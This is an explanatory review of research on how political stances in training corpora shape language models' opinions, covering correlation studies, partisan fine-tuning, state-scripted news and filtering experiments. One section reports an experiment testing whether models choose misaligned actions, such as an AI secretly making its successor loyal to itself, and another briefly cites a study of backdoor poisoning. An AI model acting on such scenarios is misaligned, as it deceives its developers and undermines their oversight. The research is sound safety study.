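Classifying stances is difficult even for people. On a test set of 200 documents, two human annotators agreed well about environmental protection (0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but only moderately about restrictive financial policy (0.48). When GPT-5.4 mini found a stance, it was right 78% of the time on average, and 69% of the time for law and order.

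All six datasets lean the same way on every policy. Their text supports expanded social welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and opposes free-market economics, budget cuts and restrictions on migration. Law and order, meaning support for tougher policing and criminal justice, has the weakest signal in most of the datasets.

A separate study, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), found a less uniform pattern in C4, the web corpus whose word-list filter deletes pages with obscene terms. A language model labelled text on 15 sensitive topics from the perspectives of several personas. C4 leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. In the Pile, by contrast, documents against free-market policy outnumber those in favour by almost three to one. The studies used different corpora, topics and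 labelling methods, so it isn't clear which explains the discrepancy. The C4 result also doesn't isolate the word-list filter's effect, because that would require the same analysis of the pages it deleted.

### Do the models' stances match?

Models mostly follow the political stances in their training corpora. Ceron and colleagues compared the eight stances in each dataset with those of the model trained on it. The correlation was 0.92 between Dolma 3 and the Olmo 3 base model, and 0.88 between RefinedWeb and Falcon 2. For Pythia and the Pile it was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and it slightly favoured restrictive migration policy although its corpus slightly opposes it. The average correlation across all seven model-dataset pairs is 0.88, but five of those pairs are stages of Olmo 3.

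The stances in the four pretraining and midtraining corpora are also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and curation largely preserve the direction of a corpus's stances but can change their strength. The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of the four, differ significantly from the two Olmo 3 datasets on foreign policy and free-market economics. On free-market economics, the stances differ in strength by a factor of about two.

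This is some evidence that ordinary filters do not reverse the politics of a corpus, even though they can considerably change its mix of forums, news and encyclopedia articles. But different teams built these corpora from different collections, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of curation as comparing one corpus before and after filtering would. All four corpora are also broad mixtures, and none was made by deliberately removing a political source.

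Post-training data make it harder to trace a model's opinions to its pretraining corpus. They contain proportionally less political text than pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided. The example conversations have significantly stronger stances than the pretraining data on five of the eight policies, and the pairs of better and worse answers do on three. But the Olmo 3 base model already leans in the same direction as the finished assistant, and the correlation between the model's opinions and the data rises only from 0.91 after midtraining to 0.96 after training on example conversations.

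### How much does the correlation prove?

Much of the 0.88 correlation could come from a shared overall lean, so it may be weaker evidence than it sounds that models adopt the stances in their data one by one. Support counts as left-leaning for four of the eight policies and as right-leaning for the other four. Any left-leaning source will therefore tend to have four positive scores and four negative ones, and any two such sources will correlate.

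The published counts for the Pile show how large this effect is. A crude model that gave all four left-leaning policies the same positive score and all four right-leaning policies the same negative score would not distinguish welfare from foreign policy, or migration from budget cuts. Its correlation with the Pile would still be 0.90, slightly higher than the average that Ceron and colleagues found for real models. With only eight policies, it is hard to show that a model follows its corpus in finer detail.

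The corpora are also so similar that a high correlation can't show which one a model learned from, let alone which source within it. Olmo 3's base model correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.96. Given those two figures, the model must correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.76 or higher, even though it wasn't trained on RefinedWeb.

An earlier study of American court cases is better evidence that a general lean doesn't explain everything. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used 32 Supreme Court cases on issues such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For every case, a survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans whether they supported the court's decision. The researchers put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each. They also searched five corpora for documents on each case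 and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5.

Two versions of the original OLMo model correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Both correlations were significantly stronger than those with Democratic voters, Republican voters or the public as a whole. This suggests that the models' answers reflected more than a left-leaning outlook, which should have matched Democrats about as well as Dolma.

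But this study also does not show that a model follows its own training data. GPT-4o, whose corpus OpenAI has not disclosed, likewise matched Dolma and two other public corpora better than it matched any group of people. Llama 3 70B correlated with a public approximation of its corpus at 0.53 and with Democrats at 0.48, too small a difference to rule out chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with the corpora.

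The method could also overstate how closely the models match the corpora. Since Llama 3 70B rated the documents, any biases it shares with the other models would make the corpora look more like those models and less like the survey respondents. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.68 on a sample of 80 documents, so such biases are possible. Xu and colleagues also found no significant correlation with post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found correlations above 0.9. One possible reason is that the example conversations in post-training data seldom discuss particular court cases.

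Most importantly, neither comparison altered a corpus. Suppose a developer removed a source that supplied 150 of the Pile sample's 459 documents favouring restrictive migration policy. The corpus's stance would fall from −0.07 to −0.27, although the source made up less than 0.1% of the sample. Correlations can't show whether the model's stance would fall by as much, by less or not at all. Experiments that add or remove text are better suited to testing this.

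### What would a test for substitution need?

The obvious experiment is to train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without Fencepost, the hypothetical ranchers' forum, and compare their answers. Researchers would need several safeguards to interpret any difference.

The test should include some policies that Fencepost discusses, such as the transfer of federal land. It should also include policies on which the forum's neighbours have strong views but the forum itself doesn't, such as farm subsidies, because a shift towards the libertarian magazine might show up only there. A few issues should be unrelated to all of these sources, so that a general change in how the model answers questions isn't mistaken for substitution.

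Measuring a model's political leaning requires more than one axis. A model that became more supportive of free markets and more liberal on social questions might keep the same position on a single left-right scale. Researchers should also report the model's separate stances and its share of refusals and contradictory answers, so that readers don't mistake a model that has stopped expressing opinions for a moderate one.

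Each version of the corpus needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose, for illustration, that chance alone makes a model's stance vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. With five runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 0.05 × √(2/5), or about 0.03. That is easily small enough to detect the fall of 0.24 in the four-source example, but not the fall of 0.02 with the leaky filter. Detecting a shift of 0.02 at two standard errors would take 50 runs per version.

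A control corpus should lose the same amount of text, chosen at random. A model trained on less text, or on text with backfill, may give slightly different answers regardless of which text was removed, so the change in the control should be subtracted from the change without Fencepost. If the stance score falls by 0.10 without Fencepost and by 0.03 in the control, removing the forum accounts for 0.07 of the drop.

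Random removal takes out almost no text about federal land, however, so it can't separate the effect of losing the ranchers' viewpoint from the effect of losing text on the subject. A second control could remove the same number of documents about federal land regardless of which side they take. A shift towards the conservationists that appears only when Fencepost is missing would point to substitution.

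Before training, researchers should also measure the stances of the remaining sources and predict the direction of the shift, because with enough sources in a corpus, almost any change will bring the model closer to one of them.

Finally, researchers can test either base models or assistants. Base models follow instructions poorly, which makes their answers inconsistent and the effect harder to detect. Assistants answer more clearly, but they have also learned from one-sided post-training data. Giving every base model the same brief post-training would make the answers easier to compare, and testing the models before and after would show whether the post-training hides the effect.

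## What happens when partisan text is added?

Most researchers have trained existing models further on partisan text, because training a new model without a particular source is expensive. The opinions expressed in the models' output usually shift towards the added text, but by widely varying amounts. Inferring the effect of removing text from the effect of adding it also requires several assumptions.

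### Six partisan corpora

The best-known early experiment is in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words, and GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next word. They built six corpora of about the same size. Three contained news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three contained Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. The researchers first used a classifier to remove text that might be hateful, so any effect came from text that a toxicity filter would mostly have kept.

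The researchers measured the models' politics with the Political Compass Test. GPT-2 wrote a reply to each proposition, and another model judged whether the reply agreed with the proposition. RoBERTa filled in the missing verb between "I" and "with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree".

Left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the left and towards liberal social views, and right-leaning text did the opposite. The most striking shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. That 6-point shift on a 20-point scale moved the model from the authoritarian half to the libertarian half. Most of the other shifts were small. Feng and colleagues suggest that the leanings a model acquires in its original pretraining are hard to change.

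The effect also depended on the type of source. On the social axis, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's score by 1.60 on average and the news corpora by 0.64. On the economic axis, news had the larger effect, at 0.90 compared with 0.61 for Reddit. The researchers attribute this to people on political forums arguing mostly about social issues, while news reports cover economics more often. This fits the idea that a source's influence on a question depends on its share of the text about that question, rather than its share of the whole corpus.

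However, these averages are hard to interpret. The left-leaning Reddit corpus alone moved the social score by 6 points, so the average size of the three Reddit shifts must be at least 2.0, which is more than the published 1.60. Shifts in opposite directions probably cancel out in that figure. RoBERTa's scores also depend heavily on how it fills in one verb. Training on argumentative threads could make it more likely to fill in "disagree" whatever the proposition.

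A corpus's political label didn't always predict the direction of the shift. Feng and colleagues split each corpus at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. The later text mostly pushed models further from the centre. But RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on later posts from right-leaning Reddit forums than after training on earlier ones, and GPT-2 showed a similar result with right-leaning news. The researchers speculate that the models picked up anti-establishment views on the economy. If so, removing such a forum for being right-wing might move the model's economic answers to the right.

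Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed but did not approach 10 or −10. If a model's stance is an average of the stances in its training text, some limit of this kind would be expected, because adding partisan text cannot move the average beyond the stance of that text.

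The form of the text may also limit its effect. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) report in *PoliTune* that training larger models on unstructured political text was an inefficient way to give them an ideology. They used Llama 3 70B to select posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums, and then to write matching instructions and well-structured partisan answers, which they used for post-training. So if training on raw forum posts shifts a model only slightly, that is weak evidence that the same views would have little influence in other forms.

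### Effects on hate speech and misinformation detection

Feng and colleagues then trained the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to recognise hate speech and misinformation. The five models performed similarly overall. On one hate speech dataset, balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless examples equal weight, ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. On misinformation, it was 88.8% for the original model and 86.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts.

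The differences were often larger for particular targets of hate speech, as these scores show (higher is better):

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
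| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Models trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. The researchers conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at recognising hate speech against dominant groups, but the results are mixed. The model trained on right-leaning news scored highest on hate speech against men, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored lowest.

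Models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting misinformation from right-leaning outlets and worse at detecting it from left-leaning ones, such as CNN. Models trained on right-leaning text showed the opposite pattern. Combining the partisan models' predictions raised balanced accuracy to 90.9%, higher than any single model's.

Partisan text can therefore affect how a model performs tasks that don't involve giving an opinion. If a developer removed Fencepost, the hypothetical ranchers' forum, the model might give the same answers about federal land but become more likely to flag ranchers' posts as abusive. A test of only policy questions would not detect that change.

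### Taking out part of the added text

One experiment comes closer to testing removal because it filtered the partisan text before adding it. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) trained three families of models further on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats, then had the models complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive completion were about 1.9 times as high for "We are" as for "They are" before this training and 4.6 times as high afterwards. The odds of a negative completion were higher for "They are", by a factor of 1.8 before training and 6.5 afterwards.

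The researchers suspected that positive sentences about "we" and negative sentences about "they" were responsible. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model on the full set of tweets and on six filtered versions, which kept half or none of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both.

Removing half of either kind lowered the biases only slightly compared with training on the full tweets. Removing all of one kind lowered them further, but only removing both brought them to about the level of the original GPT-2, or below it. Even without the negative sentences about "they", training on Republican tweets made the completions of "They are" slightly more negative, so the rest of the tweets evidently conveyed some of the hostility.

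An imperfect filter may explain part of that. The researchers identified positive and negative sentences with VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool that probably missed some sarcasm and coded insults. The test also measured tone, and a model can stop generating insults about political opponents without any change in the policy positions it expresses.

### State-scripted news from China

A more recent experiment compares a source directly with its neighbours. Newspapers in China sometimes print articles that the central government has scripted, and earlier research had traced many of these articles to their scripts. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on one of three Chinese-language corpora:

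- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from newspapers that the state also controls, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages, matched by length, with pages that shared much wording with the researchers' collections of state-coordinated text removed

The researchers chose Llama 2 because its original corpus contained very little Chinese, and therefore probably almost none of the scripted text. They trained each version on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, saving a copy after every 6,400 examples. They then gave the original model and every copy the same brief post-training in English so that they could answer questions.

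The test consisted of 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the original model's answer with the further-trained model's answer and picked the one more favourable to China. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

After only 6,400 scripted examples, the win rate was almost 80%. Unscripted news and general web pages also made the model more favourable to the government, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

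The ranking doesn't hold for every question. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules and government influence over the results, while the model trained on web pages called the elections fair and wrongly described the system as multi-party.

A win rate also measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so slightly warmer wording counts the same as a complete reversal. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. With 144 questions, a win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which doesn't cover chance differences between training runs.

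Several checks support the main result. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training didn't simply make the model more positive about every government. The researchers also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, and reached the same conclusions. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese weakened the effect, which shows that the finished assistant's answers depend partly on post-training.

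The gap between scripted and unscripted news is harder to attribute to the scripting, because the two sets of articles may have covered different subjects within topic categories as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics".

### Spillover between languages

The scripted news was in simplified Chinese, but Waight and colleagues also tested the model trained on it with the questions about China in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, in line with how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones.

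Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found a much more even spread across languages. They used English party manifestos to tune two multilingual models towards the left or the right, and the models' opinions shifted almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The contrast could be because Weeber and colleagues trained the models on preferred and rejected answers rather than on running text, or because their five languages share an alphabet and many words.

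A neighbouring source can therefore be in another language. If a developer removed an English-language forum, Spanish or German text on the same questions might still influence the model's answers in English.

### What the ranking suggests about removal

Comparing the three versions of Llama 2 is somewhat like studying removal with backfill, because all three were trained on the same number of examples. The model trained on unscripted news shows what could happen if a developer replaced every scripted article with one from a related source, and the model trained on web pages shows the result of using ordinary Chinese text instead. Both were less favourable to the government than the model trained on scripted news, but more favourable than the original model.

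Similarly, in the four-source example, when all of Fencepost's share goes to the libertarian magazine, the average stance falls from 0.24 to 0.09 but still favours the land transfer. By analogy, a developer who removed scripted articles from a Chinese corpus should expect the model's support for the government to weaken, but not to become neutrality or criticism. At least one developer has attempted something comparable. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering steps meant to keep Russian state propaganda out of a multilingual model's training data.

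This is an inference, because nobody trained one model on all three Chinese corpora and another on the same mixture without the scripted news. Scripted articles would also make up only a small part of the Chinese text in a real corpus, so removing them would probably have a smaller effect than replacing all the added text.

The original model's lack of Chinese training text also complicates the comparison. Most of its information about China presumably came from English sources, so almost any Chinese text might have made its answers more favourable by introducing a Chinese perspective on these questions for the first time. A model already trained on a lot of Chinese text might respond differently. The web pages aren't an independent source either, since censorship affects what people in China publish online.

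### Why adding text is not the reverse of removing it

Even in the simple averaging model, adding text from a source changes the average stance less than removing the same amount. In the four-source example, removing Fencepost lowers the average from 0.24 to 0. Doubling the Fencepost text instead raises its share from 30% to 46% (60 parts out of 130) and the average to 0.37, an increase of 0.13.

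An experiment that adds more of a source the model was already trained on can therefore understate the effect of removing it. This may partly explain why most of the shifts Feng and colleagues found were small, since both of their models had already been trained on large amounts of web text. The problem is smaller in Waight and colleagues' experiment because Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese text.

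The order of training can cause the opposite error. Training a network on new text partly overwrites what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Waight and colleagues warn that the state-scripted articles probably had extra influence because the model was trained on them last. Ordinary pretraining would mix such articles in with everything else.

Suppose a model trained on every source except Fencepost has an average stance of 0. If Fencepost's posts had made up 30% of the mixture from the start, the average would have been 0.24. If the model is instead trained on them last, and they count as much as a 60% share would, the average is 0.48. A researcher who took 0.48 as the effect of leaving Fencepost out would overestimate that effect by a factor of two. Studies that add text to a finished model can make both errors at once, and their results don't show which is larger.

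It is also unclear how the effect depends on the amount of text. Under the averaging model, it depends on a source's share of the training data. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents compromised models of very different sizes to a similar degree, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. That study concerned backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. Opinions may well work differently, because a corpus usually contains many competing views.

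Model size adds more uncertainty, because GPT-2 and RoBERTa are tiny by current standards and even Llama 2 13B is small. Waight and colleagues also asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and English. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. These results don't suggest that the influence of Chinese text fades in more capable models, but the two models differ in far more than size.

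Adding text could still reveal more about substitution than these experiments measured. For example, researchers could add Fencepost's posts to a model's training data and check which arguments become rarer in its answers. If the libertarian magazine's arguments about property rights became rarer but the conservationists' arguments did not, Fencepost would mainly be competing with the magazine, so the magazine would be more likely than the conservationists to gain influence if a developer removed Fencepost.

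## What happens when a body of text is removed?

Nobody appears to have removed a single political outlet, forum or subculture from a pretraining corpus and then measured the resulting model's opinions, so warnings about such removals rest on other evidence. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, describes an annotator who objected that deleting one sentence would mean a "loss of some political points of view". The paper predicts that models trained without such views could not represent them and would spread particular leanings. For support it cites *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, which tested the effect of adding partisan text.

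Ceron and colleagues note that most work on the political opinions of language models examines the models' answers or their post-training, not the text they learned from. This partly explains the gap in evidence. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment that removed discussion of AI and from models trained only on text published before a certain year.

### Removing discussion of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues asked whether AI models behave worse because they learn from so many stories and warnings about AI behaving badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They left one model's data unfiltered, and for another they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from both stages.

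The filter removes any document that contains certain blocklisted terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "LLM". Other terms count only in combination, so the filter also removes documents that contain both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers tuned the list on 529 documents they had labelled. They aimed to catch all 230 that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

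They replaced the removed text with documents drawn at random from the remaining text, so the filtered model trained on some pages more often. This backfill matches the proportional case in the four-source example.

Each of the test's 4,174 questions put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and the other 1,503 from textbook material.

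Tice and colleagues also trained models on extra documents, written by language models, about AIs in the situations from the article questions. In one set the AI always behaves well, and in the other it always behaves badly. Each set made up about 1% of the training data. They made no documents for the textbook questions, so results on those questions show whether an effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what its developers or users want.

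| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, article questions | Assistant, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% | 11% | 9% |

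Filtering lowered the base model's rate by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions, but the rate stayed well above zero. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it much further, even though all the original discussion of AI was still in the corpus. Doing both lowered it slightly more.

Part of the 14-point fall may come from the test format, because the unfiltered model was the most likely to choose an option based on its position. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%, and any position bias pulls a score towards 50%. On most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. Suppose a model with a true rate of 31% picks the first option regardless of content on a fifth of the questions. It would pick the first option about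 60% of the time overall, and its measured rate would be about 35%. A bias of that size would explain 4 of the 14 points.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each corpus, so their error estimates cover differences in prompt wording but not chance differences between training runs. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so a political version of the experiment with five runs on each of two corpora would cost about $350,000, which may help explain why nobody has done it.

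### What did the filtered model learn from instead?

After filtering, the model's answers moved further from 50%, the result expected from guessing. If filtering had only erased the model's idea of how an AI behaves, they should have moved towards 50%. Something in the remaining text, or in what the model inferred from it, therefore favoured the better action. This may have been text about how people should behave when others trust them with a job.

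The model's view of AI may also have come from text about machines that the blocklist missed. The rule about combinations removes a page that calls a robot dangerous but can keep one that calls a robot helpful. Because this rule accounted for most of the flagged documents, the remaining mentions of robots were probably more favourable than the original ones. If the model learned its view of AI from them, that would be substitution in the strict sense, with favourable pages about robots as the neighbouring source. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't trace the answers to particular documents.

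On a personality test of about 8,000 questions, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had not learned well how an AI should behave and so answered more randomly. Each question has two answers that indicate a high level of a trait and two that indicate a low level, so guessing gives a score of 50%, and a model that normally scores low on psychopathy will score higher if it starts to guess. The filtered model was also closer to 50% on ordinary traits such as agreeableness. The same removal seems to have produced more random answers on this test and a clear shift on another.

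The results also fit poorly with the simple averaging model. Suppose documents about well-behaved AIs count for a share w of the relevant text and would produce a misaligned rate of zero on their own. To lower the rate from 45% to 9%, w would have to be 80%, because 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. An equal amount of text about badly behaved AIs should then raise the rate to 0.09 + 0.80, or 89%, but it rose only to 51%. When the researchers instead added this text in a final stretch of continued pretraining, the rate reached 73%. The timing of the text evidently mattered as well as its share, and the researchers have no clear explanation for some of these patterns.

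The blocklist was also much broader than a filter for one viewpoint, because it removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as hostile writing. The flagged documents included a news report on a public discussion of military AI ethics, which mentioned a robot that finds land mines, and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. The equivalent for Fencepost, the hypothetical ranchers' forum, would be a filter that deleted most writing about federal land, whichever side it took. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing a viewpoint from the effect of removing most writing on the subject.

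AI conduct is also an unusual subject because the prompts told the model that it was an AI, so documents about AIs described the character it was supposed to play. A model answering a question about grazing permits isn't playing a rancher, so a forum could influence its answer less or in a different way.

### Missing knowledge and missing opinions

Filtering can leave a model with little knowledge of a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data, deleting individual tokens where possible instead of whole documents. The loss of medical ability grew with model size, and for the largest models it was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in computing power. Post-training could still teach the filtered models how to respond to medical questions.

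Opinions are harder to remove by filtering than factual knowledge, because a model can produce an opinion with little information about the subject. A model trained on no text about grazing fees may fail a quiz on them, but it can still answer yes when asked whether the fees are too high. That answer has to come from related text, general patterns of language or post-training.

In a small example from grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether models prefer correctly formed questions such as "Which girls ran?" to scrambled versions such as "Which ran girls?" Their largest model chose correctly on 58.7% of 1,000 pairs. A model trained without the sentences that showed the pattern scored 44.5%, clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the relevant text, the model tended to choose the wrong version rather than guess at random, presumably because of other word patterns in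 the corpus. Even the unfiltered model scored below 50% when it had less training data, which suggests that the wrong version was the default until enough relevant sentences overrode it.

### How much of the change survived post-training?

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Filtering still had an effect afterwards, but the size of the effect depended on the system prompt. On the article questions, the filtered model's rate was 10 points lower than the unfiltered model's with the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the setting used in the table. The gap was 6 points when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and 4 points without a system prompt. Someone who tested only one setting could easily misjudge how much the removal mattered.

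Post-training removed most of the differences in personality scores. The filtered assistant averaged 48% across seven standard tests of general ability and the unfiltered one 49%, so its lower rate of misalignment is unlikely to be the result of a weaker model.

The model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training was the worst in the table before post-training. Afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the filtered model did, on both sets of questions. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear idea of it, as other studies have found for toxic text. The filtered model had seen few examples of either good or bad conduct by AIs in high-stakes situations, and post-training didn't improve its scores in the setting shown in the table. Timing also mattered, because when the same kind of documents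 came only near the end of base training, the assistant still chose the misaligned action on about 47% of the article questions.

If political opinions work similarly, removing a partisan source could leave a model less able to recognise that source's arguments, and so harder to steer away from them later. No experiment has tested this for politics.

### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have gone much further and left out everything published after a certain date, so that they can study the past with models that contain no information about later events. These models aren't trained on any modern newspapers, forums or encyclopedias, so they show how a language model behaves when almost all of today's sources are missing.

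*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, about 98% of them from books in Harvard's library collections. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three models, the largest with 349 million parameters, trained on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals.

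Kocur's largest model gives the clearest examples of substitution, though they involve facts, not opinions. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one. Asked about the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, it answered about the uprising of 1830–31. In each case the model fluently replaced the missing event with the closest thing in its training text. Kocur tried only eight such prompts, but they show how a model can answer confidently about something its training text doesn't cover.

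Spelling allows a more exact comparison between a model and its sources. Polish writers of the period spelled a common word ending in two ways, only one of which remained standard after 1918. That spelling made up 33% of these endings in a sample of period text that Kocur had kept out of training, and 27% in the largest model's writing, a difference well within the margin of error. On this small point, the model reproduced the mixture in its corpus, much as the averaging model predicts. Two modern Polish models used the later spelling more than 95% of the time, even when a heading identified the text as coming from a 1905 newspaper. They used the older spelling more often when given four passages from the period, but still less often than Kocur's models did.

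### Period prejudices

Kocur also tested whether the largest model expresses the prejudices of its time. The prompts came from period documents that didn't mention any national, ethnic or religious group. Of 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these, in random order, and judged three prejudiced.

If that proportion holds for the rest, about 1.2% of all the continuations were prejudiced. But this estimate rests on only three cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. Language models weren't reliable enough to check the rest. When five of them judged an earlier selection of 301 continuations by the same written criterion, the highest reported rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest.

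The models produced more hostile text when the prompt raised the subject. Kocur gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a standard newspaper topic of the time. The medium-sized model responded with an antisemitic stereotype about tavern-keepers. The largest wrote in the style of a population study and invented figures that contradicted each other, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines later. These samples show that a user can elicit such text, but not how often it would appear without such a prompt. To learn whether the models exaggerate the prejudice in their sources, researchers would need to apply the same criterion to the original newspapers.

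*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese, similarly warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. So leaving out modern text leaves a model with older views on these subjects rather than neutral ones.

TypewriterLM has undergone much less testing of this kind. Luo and colleagues mainly measured its knowledge of events before and after 1913, and they warn that its output may include views that people now find offensive. They also found that their date filter let in some later text, because library catalogues may date a journal by its first issue, even for volumes published much later. An early version of the model had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the researchers traced to a congressional journal that began in 1789. They point out that modern social values could also get into the training data,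 and would be harder to detect than a date.

### Whose opinions does an old model have?

People in the same period disagreed with each other, so a model trained on their writing has no single outlook to learn. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that accounts for this, with 866 questions whose answers come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, in the view of Baman Das Basu, a nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu gave the credit to Indians. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

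The test included Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Its developers used the same architecture and amount of computing power to train a second model on web text, according to the project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The pair allows an unusually close comparison of old and modern training text. Underwood and colleagues checked which of several possible answers each model gave the highest probability.

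| Type of question | Trained on pre-1931 text | Trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing from a specified perspective | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The old text helped on every type of question, but the older model still chose a wrong answer about three-quarters of the time on questions about a specified perspective. Some of the wrong answers were written in the style of another period, so part of the older model's advantage may come from recognising old-fashioned prose. Having the right sources in the corpus evidently didn't guarantee that the model would attribute views to the right people.

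Commercial models did better than the historical ones when the models had to write their own answers. A large model trained on many sources can therefore imitate a period view that it wouldn't express by default, and may do so better than a smaller model trained only on that period. Underwood and colleagues also doubt that modelling surviving texts is the same as modelling the minds of the people who wrote them. The written record is a biased sample of what people did and thought, much as the posts on a forum may come mostly from its most active members.

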